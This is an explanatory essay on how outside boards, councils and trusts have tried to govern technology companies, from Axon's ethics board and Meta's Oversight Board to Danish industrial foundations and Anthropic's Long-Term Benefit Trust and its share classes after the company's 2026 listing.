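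Axon's ethics board broke with the company over a drone armed with a Taser. The board studied the idea for more than a year, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In the version it saw, police would use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. A majority opposed the idea twice, as WIRED's *Axon’s Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations* reported, and in spring 2022 the members voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need. They had also started on a public report.

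In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, announced a much larger plan. Axon would install Taser drones in schools and other public places and connect them to live surveillance cameras. Smith compared the drones to fire sprinklers. According to Fortune (2022), a drone could ram the attacker if its Taser failed. The board's chairman, Barry Friedman, told WIRED that Axon had never asked the board to review any use in schools. The board had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance.

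Before the announcement, the members had pleaded with the company to hold back. On June 6 nine of them resigned, saying that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Schuett and colleagues, among others, write that the board had eleven members, but the 8 to 4 vote a few weeks earlier implies twelve, as Fortune reports.

Smith had told the Associated Press that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He paused the project three days after announcing it. In The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers*, he called the resignations "unfortunate" and admitted that Axon had moved quickly after the shooting.

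The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but the plan had also alarmed many people outside the board, and the two influences are hard to separate. Axon remained interested in drones and bought a maker of military drones the following year, The Markup reported. Smith's company had the board's vote and its reasons when he went ahead, so a lack of information did not cause the dispute. By late 2022 Axon had a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products.

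### Boards inside Google DeepMind and Microsoft

When the founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sold the company to Google in January 2014, they tried to secure more than an advisory board. Google agreed to an ethics board as part of the deal. According to 9to5Google, which drew on reporting in the magazine *1843*, the two companies had also signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The contract was meant to keep Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally. It gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind might build, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

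On paper this was hard power, and no other board in this section had anything comparable. But the public could not tell whether it worked, because DeepMind refused for years to name the board's members or describe their discussions. When The Guardian asked about the board in January 2016, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that it was "progressing very well" and that it was internal. All three founders were rumored to be members. If so, some of the people building the technology were also overseeing it, and would have been poorly placed to notice their own blind spots.

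DeepMind's founders later negotiated for more independence, and one proposal would have given the company a legal structure like a nonprofit's. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing. DeepMind had the most bargaining power before the sale, when it could still turn Google down or choose another buyer. Afterwards it needed the consent of an owner that also supplied its money and computing power.

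According to Schuett and colleagues, DeepMind's internal Institutional Review Committee oversees the company's human rights policy and played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Microsoft has a similar body called Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research), which advises the company's leaders on the opportunities and problems that AI creates. Aether had about 20 members when Schuett and colleagues wrote, and it regularly invites engineers to its working groups.

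Internal committees like these can advise on a product while engineers are still designing it, and they can ask the engineers how it works. Google's outside council would have met at most four times a year. But internal members are less independent, because their careers depend on the executives they advise. Outsiders also have little chance of finding out when those executives have overruled the committee.

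### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but can only advise it on policy. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds a purpose trust and appoints its trustees. The trust funds a separate company that employs the board's members as contractors. When Schuett and colleagues examined it, the board had an annual budget of $20 million and 22 part-time members on six-figure pay. Members can serve up to three three-year terms and help choose their successors.

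The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes how the board reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The board compares a decision with Meta's policies, values and human rights commitments, then upholds or overturns it, and Meta must comply. In one 2026 case, the board overturned Meta's decision on an AI-generated sexualized video. The board can also recommend a general rule, which Meta is free to reject.

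The Oversight Board has made more than 300 recommendations to Meta since January 2021. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts "implementation or progress" on 74% of them, and the board requires Meta to prove that it has carried out a recommendation. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives the figure as about 75% implemented, which sounds more complete than the board's wording.

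Meta's records are less flattering. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. An appendix from Meta tracks 89 of them and lists 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and 2 as having no further updates. About three quarters of the tracked recommendations were therefore unfinished, though the list covers only part of the total and so does not contradict the board's figure. Neither count distinguishes a clearer notice to users from a change that costs Meta money.

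Some of the changes had measurable effects. In 2022 the board ruled on posts by Iranian protesters, and Instagram posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" ("death to Khamenei") later rose by 29%, according to Mr Branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). Meta also followed the board's guidance on telling users when it removes a post because a government has reported it as illegal. Turner reports that over one year the rate of such notices rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. In 2024 Meta adopted a recommendation to label content made or altered with AI.

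The board's work is still expanding. It has begun to review how Meta disables whole accounts, and it is advising on expanding Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, to more countries. Its funding is less secure. Meta reduced it in 2026 and reportedly planned further cuts for the next two years, according to *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028*. The $13 million lets the board continue through 2028, but Meta has not committed to any funding after that. Although a trust can protect members from losing their pay over one unpopular decision, the company can still decline to refill it.

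An AI company could copy this arrangement by letting an outside board make binding decisions on, say, whether a chatbot was right to refuse a request. Meta's example offers less guidance on dangerous models, because the board mostly reviews decisions that Meta has already made. Reversing a decision on one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas reversing the release of a new model could cost an AI company billions of dollars. That difference may explain why Meta accepted binding decisions on posts and why no AI company has given an ethics board the power to reverse a model release.

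### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced the council's eight members on October 14. The company had already consulted many of them informally about parental controls for ChatGPT. OpenAI's earlier *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* said that the council would advise on products, research and policy, but that OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make". Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the council has no power over releases.

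*OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* reported that OpenAI's council had no suicide prevention expert while the company faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. A council can correct only the oversights its members notice, and the company chooses the members.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, and he suggested that the feature would increase growth and revenue.

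The advisers later unanimously opposed adult mode. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access the feature, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. One adviser cited people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT and said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI continued to work on the feature.

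The council's concern about minors had a technical basis. At one point OpenAI's age check mistook about 12% of underage users for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* put the number of underage users at 100 million a week. If the error rate held for all of them, the system would have let about 12 million minors through.

OpenAI postponed the launch in early March 2026, saying it wanted to focus on other products, and shelved it indefinitely later that month. By then employees and investors had also objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The council correctly warned of a serious risk before the launch, but its unanimous advice was not enough on its own. The advice may have mattered indirectly, since employees and investors who were already uneasy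 could now cite eight experts.

The council had an easier time with a feature OpenAI already wanted. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, February 2026) said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact and that the company was working closely with experts from the council.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical principles or advisers mainly for public relations. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who worked at Google, used the term to criticize the company's 2019 council, Common Dreams reported. OpenAI drew similar suspicion in 2025, when it appointed a commission to advise on its charitable work during a dispute over its commercial plans. The Decoder headlined its article *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem*. Robert Ross, a public health expert on the commission, later joined the well-being council.

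Google's council fits the charge fairly well, because Google got publicity for a panel with no authority, then closed it before it gave any advice, though Bryson's account of the planned meeting is evidence that its organizers were sincere. DeepMind's secrecy made its ethics board indistinguishable from an empty promise.

Axon's board is the best evidence that advice can change what a company does. Companies and advisers both tend to exaggerate the influence of advice, but the nine members who resigned had good reason to portray Axon as ignoring it. Their statement still credited the company with keeping facial recognition out of its products and withdrawing the social media tool. Meta's board can also point to changes that it required Meta to prove it had made.

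Those changes do not show whether advice works when following it requires a large sacrifice. Most of the successes involved little sacrifice, and a company could accept dozens of easy recommendations but reject the one that would have prevented a disaster. Axon's decision on facial recognition is the clearest exception, but the company rejected the same board's advice on drones three years later.

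Publishing a board's advice makes it easier to tell whether the board has real influence. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in an article quoted by Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), proposed that Google's next board make specific recommendations in public and that Google report whether it had followed them and why. Meta's board largely works this way, and Axon's published two annual reports. By contrast, the public learned of the OpenAI council's objections from the Wall Street Journal.

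Even with full publication, the company still makes the decision. Schuett and colleagues briefly raise the more radical possibility of letting an ethics board appoint one or more of the company's directors. The ethics board would then have a way to act on advice that managers had refused, and investors would have a much stronger reason to ask who chose its members.

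## The case for a self-perpetuating trust that chooses directors

Outside experts who can appoint and dismiss a company's directors do not depend on managers to accept their advice. Anthropic gave this power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose a majority of the board. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation already allowed its directors to weigh the public's interests against profit. But without the trust, ordinary shareholders would still have elected those directors, and nobody else could have removed or sued them.

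When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it noted that companies also tend to pay directors in shares. A director can therefore lose both money and her seat for delaying a lucrative model, but may lose neither for neglecting the public. The trust, which Anthropic called "a different kind of stockholder", holds shares that carry votes for directors but no meaningful claim on profits, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company.

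The argument depends on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction brings to people who never agreed to it. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company over its terms. People who lose electricity because a hacker used an AI model to attack the grid have no contract with the model's developer and no way to charge it for the risk. Regulation often addresses part of this problem, but Anthropic argued that AI was advancing faster than the law. On this view, an ordinary board may be enough for a furniture maker, but the case for a trust gets stronger the more harm a company could do to outsiders.

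A trust of this kind is mainly a defense against investor pressure. Small shareholders might sell a cautious AI developer to a bidder who plans to release its models faster, as in Hart and Zingales's account of amoral drift. Trustees who elect most of the board know that their votes matter, and they would receive none of the money from the sale. Unless the governing documents contain an override, only the trustees could replace most of the directors, even if a bidder bought every ordinary share.

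Anthropic left the company's decisions to the board. It did not expect trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, and wanted them to concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure that executives had reason to test new models carefully instead of racing to release them. The first trustees included the heads of a policy research group and a global health charity, who would have struggled to manage an AI company alongside those jobs. Directors meet regularly, see management's papers and owe legal duties for what they decide. Directors who expect trustees to review their record before re-electing them may act differently even if none are dismissed.

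### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary private trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has no such people. According to a commentary on JD Supra, an arrangement like the one at Patagonia, the clothing company, may not be a true trust, since nobody would have standing to enforce its terms.

Charitable trusts solve this problem because the state attorney general can enforce them, as CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* explains. In 2002 the trust that funds the Milton Hershey School planned to sell its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey Foods. Pennsylvania's attorney general asked a court to require the court's approval for any sale, according to a petition that Brody cites in the *Indiana Law Journal*, and the trust dropped the plan the next month. The trustees' duty was to the school,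 which might have been better off with the money in other investments, so a charity that controls a company may not want to keep it.

A noncharitable purpose trust can make the company's own mission its purpose, but attorneys general do not normally supervise such trusts. Delaware law provides for an "enforcer" instead. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which took effect in August 2025 and covers existing trusts, a trust is valid without any identifiable beneficiary as long as its purpose is possible to achieve. The founding document can name an enforcer, who may go to court to enforce the trust's terms. If nobody is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone. Enforcers owe fiduciary duties unless the document provides otherwise.

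A citizen who fears a dangerous AI model cannot ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, because that requires more than a "general public interest" in the trust's purpose. The founding document can also reserve enforcement for one person, so a company that drafts it has great influence over who can later sue the trustees. Morley and colleagues explain that the drafters of Anthropic's trust chose the company itself and groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough. Shareholders have an obvious reason to sue trustees who sacrifice profits for safety, but much less reason to sue trustees who do too little for safety.

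Delaware also lets a purpose trust last indefinitely. Courts traditionally limited the life of private trusts so that people could not control property long after their deaths. Pennsylvania Statutes' *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* still bars enforcement of a noncharitable purpose trust after 21 years. The Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations* abolishes these limits for personal property, including company shares, although trustees must generally distribute land after 110 years. In 2019, Oregon instead created a "stewardship trust" specifically for businesses. Oregon State Bar's *2019 Or L Ch 162 report and law Stewardship Trusts* (2025) explains that restrictions in the Uniform Trust Code, a model law for the states, made ordinary purpose trusts awkward for this use.

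A trust's long life is useful only if its purpose stays the same. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that a PBC's commitment lasts only while successive shareholders support it, whereas careful drafting can make a trust's purpose permanent. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* permits changes to the purpose only through a few set procedures. If a trust has an enforcer but no beneficiaries, a change by agreement normally needs the enforcer's consent or written non-objection. Drafters can still choose flexibility over permanence, as Anthropic's did by letting a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

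A nonprofit parent, such as the OpenAI Foundation, often owns a large financial stake in the business, and attorneys general can supervise it. Since 1969, federal tax law has made this structure difficult for many American foundations by penalizing private foundations that, together with people connected to them, hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, describes a tax of 10% on the value of the excess holding, followed by a tax of 200% if the foundation keeps it. Congress had feared that foundations would neglect charity to run businesses, but in 2018 it exempted some foundations that own all of a company's voting stock and give its profits to charity. A noncharitable purpose trust avoids the limit but gives up a charity's tax exemption.

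### Foundations, a newspaper and a clothing company

Denmark has the most experience with companies controlled this way. A founder gives shares to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit that owns a business, and cannot take them back. The foundation's board usually chooses its own successors. It appoints the company's directors and often expects to approve the choice of chief executive. Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, estimates that foundation-owned companies account for about 5% of Danish employment but half the country's research and development and 70% of its stock market value.

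Most of these foundations aim to preserve the company and to spend its dividends on a good cause. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, controls the brewer and supports science. A government agency, the Foundation Authority, checks that foundations obey the law and their charters. It can demand information, and foundations need its approval to change their charters or to make any extraordinary decision that might endanger their purpose. It can also replace a foundation's board, though it rarely does. It has no say in ordinary business decisions.

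Britain's best-known case is the Guardian, which *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2012) lists among foundation-owned businesses. The Scott family put the newspaper into a trust in 1936 to protect its independence. The Scott Trust has been a limited company since 2008, but it still owns the Guardian's parent company and appoints the editor. It has supported the newspaper through many years of losses, largely with money from selling its share of Auto Trader, a car-sales business. The case shows that such an owner can put a mission ahead of profit for decades if it has another source of money.

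Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave up ownership of the company in 2022. Groff and Gary describe how the family transferred the voting shares, about 2% of the company, to a purpose trust and the nonvoting shares to a nonprofit. The trust runs Patagonia as a business, and the nonprofit spends the profits on fighting climate change and protecting undeveloped land. The German engineering company Bosch also separates money from control. A charitable foundation owns nearly all of its shares but has no votes.

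Patagonia is a closer legal model for an AI company than Novo Nordisk or Carlsberg, because its trust holds votes but does not receive the profits. But an AI company's trust has to restrain investors who have already put in billions of dollars and from whom the company may need more. Duke University's *Business Succession Planning Using a Purpose Trust* (2023) describes the typical user of such a trust as an owner who is leaving the business and fears what a buyer would do to it. The Chouinards, who owned Patagonia, had no outside shareholders to persuade, unlike the founders of Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board later took the company's owner to court.

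### Novo Nordisk's new board

In November 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its votes to replace most of the board of Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation owned just over a quarter of the company's shares but controlled 77% of the votes, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). Novo Nordisk had been losing customers to its American rival Eli Lilly, and by early November its shares had fallen 51% since the start of the year.

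The board had already removed the chief executive in May, and his successor, Mike Doustdar, had announced a restructuring with thousands of job cuts. The foundation supported Doustdar but also wanted new directors. The board offered to add people with particular skills while keeping some continuity. The board's chairman, Helge Lund, said in a statement reproduced by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) that the directors had considered the foundation's voting majority and decided to call a shareholders' meeting.

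The company announced the meeting on October 21 and held it on November 14. Lund and six other independent directors stepped down, leaving on the board the chief executive of the foundation's investment company and four directors chosen by employees. Novo Nordisk (2025) reported that shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, including its own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chairman of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained. A large Californian teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes, according to Mint's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025), but neither fund could have changed the result.

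Sørensen's reasons were almost entirely commercial. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) wanted him to help the company regain its "growth momentum" and then find a permanent successor. BioSpace reported that he told investors the old board had perhaps been too slow to recognize changes in the American market, and that he wanted directors with experience of consumer businesses. The foundation's stated vision is to improve people's health and the sustainability of society, but he did not accuse the directors of neglecting either. An ordinary investor with 77% of the votes might have done the same for the same reasons.

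The foundation can reasonably reply that a healthy company is part of its mission, because dividends pay for its philanthropy. But this means that its mission and its financial interest did not conflict. The case is good evidence that a self-perpetuating body can replace a board within weeks, even at one of Europe's largest companies. It gives no indication of whether the foundation would dismiss directors for making too much money at patients' expense.

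It also shows how a guardian can become too close to the company. Sørensen was Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. He remained chairman of the foundation after becoming chairman of the company, so he now leads both the company's board and the body that judges it. He described the arrangement as temporary and expected to stay for two or three years. *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk* (Kongskov, 2026) reports that Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, would never do the same. She preferred to make sure that the brewer's board understood any "red lines" the foundation had. In the same article, Kasper Meisner Nielsen, co-author of the study of directors' sudden deaths, warned that the affair could damage international investors' opinion of Danish foundations.

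### What researchers have found

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with tens of thousands of others. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving past age 40, compared with 10% for other companies. This exaggerates the benefit, because founders often wait about 30 years before creating a foundation, and by then many weak companies have closed. But even among companies that reached age 30, only 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared by age 60, compared with 80% of the rest.

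The foundation-owned companies also relied less on debt. Shareholders' equity financed an average of 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at the other companies. After adjusting for size, profitability and industry, Thomsen and colleagues found a difference of 11 percentage points, or about 6 when they compared foundation-owned companies with family-owned ones. A company with less debt can survive a bad year more easily, but it may also pass up chances to expand.

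Foundation-owned companies lost an average of 0.13 top executives a year, about twice as many as other companies, but they also had more executives. Once the researchers adjusted for this and other differences, foundation-owned companies had about 0.07 fewer departures a year than other companies. After a year of losses, this difference disappeared because departures rose more sharply at foundation-owned companies, although this pattern was not clear among large companies. Foundations seem to be patient with managers until results turn bad, which fits what happened at Novo Nordisk.

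Thomsen's review of the research finds little sign that foundation-owned companies are badly run, though economists might expect them to be, because nobody can take them over and their foundations' boards answer mostly to themselves. In a sample drawn from Denmark's 300 largest nonfinancial companies between 1982 and 1992, foundation-owned companies had similar returns and sales growth to the others. A later study, covering 2000 to 2012, found that large foundation-owned companies were more profitable than other large companies, but small ones were less profitable than their peers. Foundations whose boards chose their own members did at least as well financially as those with members appointed from outside.

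In the later study, foundation-owned companies grew by an average of 4.8% a year, compared with 6.7% for others. Over twelve years, a company would grow by about 76% at the first rate and 118% at the second. One reason for the slower growth may be that foundations avoid mergers and share sales that would reduce their control.

None of this proves that foundation ownership causes good results, since founders may choose this structure for companies that are already stable. The most useful test compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not, and found no significant effect on performance. German investors were less enthusiastic about foundation ownership. Share prices tended to rise after announcements that a foundation was reducing its stake (22 cases), but did not fall significantly after announcements of an increase (30 cases).

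Most of this research measures financial health. *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, an IE University article by one of the researchers involved, describes a newer study that comes closer to measuring a mission. Across 28 countries, foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings than conventional companies. Such ratings depend partly on what companies disclose, and conscientious founders may be more likely to set up foundations. Foundations with an interest in the results also support some of this research. For example, the Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project to compare foundation-owned companies around the world with other businesses.

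### From breweries to AI laboratories

These companies differ most from an AI developer in how they pay for growth. Thomsen and colleagues say that foundation ownership suits companies that can finance much of their own expansion. AI developers have had to raise enormous sums from investors to buy computing power, often long before revenue could cover the cost.

Special voting shares solve part of this problem. A Danish foundation that wants to keep its majority may have to limit how many new voting shares the company sells, whereas a trust with a separate class of shares can keep its right to elect directors however many ordinary shares the company issues. But investors can still refuse to provide more money if they dislike the trustees' choices. A company that expects to run out of cash in a year has to take that threat seriously, regardless of its charter.

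AI companies also change much faster than most of the businesses in these studies. Danish founders usually donate a mature business whose products and risks they understand, whereas Anthropic created its trust about two years after its founding, when nobody could know what the company would become. Thomsen finds that large size and heavy research spending go with better results in foundation-owned companies, which is encouraging for AI developers. But patience is an advantage mainly when a company has time to correct its mistakes. An AI company can release a model in an afternoon, while the Novo Nordisk Foundation needed more than three weeks to replace a board even with 77% of the votes.

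The guardians also have different incentives. A Danish foundation benefits when its company survives and pays dividends. An AI company's trustees might have to support a delay that loses the company customers, or even its lead over a less careful competitor. Trustees without a financial stake are freer to do this, but they also lose no money if they are inattentive. None of the Danish studies measured whether foundations would accept such a sacrifice. The Scott Trust has accepted losses at the Guardian, but it could cover them with its own money.

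Denmark also has a regulator that can investigate a foundation and remove its board. Thomsen cautions that foundation ownership succeeds only in a climate of good governance, which nobody can take for granted. Delaware has no comparable regulator for noncharitable purpose trusts. If an AI company's trustees stopped doing their job, someone with the legal right to enforce the trust would have to notice and be willing to sue.

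## How Anthropic's trust works since the company went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026 (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) kept its right to elect four of the company's seven directors. Seven of the co-founders gained the power to decide the other three seats and almost everything else shareholders vote on, through a single new share. Employees also received special shares, for use in a few kinds of dispute.

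Directors chosen by the trust had only recently become a majority of the board. Anthropic had planned for this since 2021, but for most of that time the trust had chosen few directors or none.

### The design of 2023

Anthropic's first large investment agreement, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, the company asked lawyers and scholars to look for weaknesses in the plan and replaced the committee with a trust.

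The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year of searching and interviews, and left the trustees to choose later members. The first five were Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research group; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety.

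After a funding round in 2023, Anthropic created Class T stock for the trust alone to hold. The stock let the trustees elect and remove directors. The number they could choose would grow as the company passed certain dates and fundraising milestones, reaching a majority within four years at the latest. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in what it called an experiment, and because it thought a young company often works best with few people to satisfy. In the same round, investors got a board seat, elected by those who invested then or later.

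Anthropic also agreed to notify the trust before taking certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter: a handover of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and a transfer of most of the company's shares. The trustees cannot veto either step. They can only ask the directors to stop it, or replace directors who refuse.

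### Late appointments and empty seats

Under an early version of the charter, the trust could elect two of five directors from July 2024 and three from that November, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Its chosen directors first formed a majority in April 2026, about seventeen months after the trust gained the right to elect one.

During the same period, the trust lost Matheny and Christiano, the two AI safety experts among its five trustees. Matheny left because of a potential conflict of interest, and Christiano went to the US government's new AI Safety Institute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that neither had been replaced by May 31, 2024. The trustees were also slow to replace a director who had left the board, a delay that *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticized. These delays don't prove that anyone was holding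 the trust back. Part-time trustees with demanding jobs may take a long time to recruit a director, but their right to elect directors has no effect on the board until they use it.

Another clause would have weakened the trust's majority even if it had arrived on time. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required certain matters to be approved by either the investors' director or 61% of the board. Anthropic did not publish the list of matters. Three directors out of five make 60%, so the trust's directors could not have approved these matters on their own. By September 2026, the charter no longer contained the clause.

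On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, to the board. He joined three other directors whose seats the trust controlled: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur. The trust did not control the other three seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.

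The majority lasted less than seven weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty on October 7, when loops described the structure. That left three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest. So for more than four months, while Anthropic prepared to go public, Dario Amodei could have decided any vote in which the two groups opposed each other. The directors may never have split that way, but the trustees could have ruled out such a tie by filling the empty seat.

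Shah was the only original trustee still serving in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three other trustees. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* five days before the company filed for its listing. The fifth seat was still vacant when Anthropic issued its final prospectus in November.

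Anthropic told investors that it intends the trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg's short biographies of the four trustees don't mention any work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. Trustees who mainly choose directors can do much of their job with good judgment about people, but they would need technical help to tell whether a director was overlooking a danger in a new model.

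### Five classes of stock

Anthropic set out its new structure in the preliminary prospectus it filed on October 26. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the same division of power in the final version. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote, in which the founders have 50.1%, elects three.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Yes |
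| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

In September, Anthropic merged the 1,000 shares of Class T stock into one. This didn't change the trust's power, because the trust held all the Class T stock both before and after.

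The founders' Class F share is more unusual. Mark Zuckerberg would lose control of Meta if he sold enough of his shares, but Lichtenberg calculates that Anthropic's co-founders could give away 98% of their stake and still have a say over the controlling vote. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together come to roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Selling new shares to the public does not dilute their say either.

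The co-founders who share this power are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder, as Dina reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (2026).

A majority of the founders still in the group decides how to vote the Class F share, which means four founders if all seven remain. If no majority can agree, the share's votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A shareholders split 60 to 40 in favor of a candidate for one of the three general seats, Class F would split the same way and the candidate would win with 60% overall. So if the founders deadlock, Class A shareholders decide, including the founders who own Class A stock. In most other cases, Anthropic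 warned investors, Class A holders cannot affect the result "regardless of how they vote".

Amazon and Google have even less formal influence. Zinner puts their holdings just after the offering at 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, all in Class N. If either sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain a vote, but all Class A holders together share only 49.9% of the vote.

Commentators disagree about who controls the company. Mowshowitz writes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through Class F, while the headline of Kahn's article describes the trust as controlling the board. Under the prospectus, the founders and the trust each control a separate election. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, cautions against adding the two powers together like percentages of one vote. The founders cannot use their 50.1%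 to elect the four trust directors, and the trust cannot use its share to pass or block an ordinary shareholder proposal. Mowshowitz's claim holds up better for daily management, since Dario Amodei runs the company and Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs its board.

The investors who had their own board seat before the listing have lost it. Under the final prospectus, the general vote fills every seat that the trust does not, and the founders hold most of that vote. An investor's representative will serve on the board in future only if the founders agree to it or cannot decide.

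### How a trust director gets and loses a seat

According to Zinner, sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote and must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. The notice lets the company object or suggest someone else, but that is much weaker than a right to refuse. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

The trustees then choose a director and vote the Class T share. No other shareholder votes in that election. For one of the four seats, however, the final prospectus requires an additional approval. That requirement fits the October wording that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors.

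Once elected, the director owes the usual duties to the company. Trustees can offer advice, but according to Anthropic's prospectus they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They do not approve new models or change what Claude may refuse to do.

The trustees can generally remove a director by voting the same share, and nobody else can do so without cause. Shareholders as a whole may still be able to remove a director for cause, such as serious misconduct. The founders hold most of the general vote, but they would need to show much more than a disagreement over policy.

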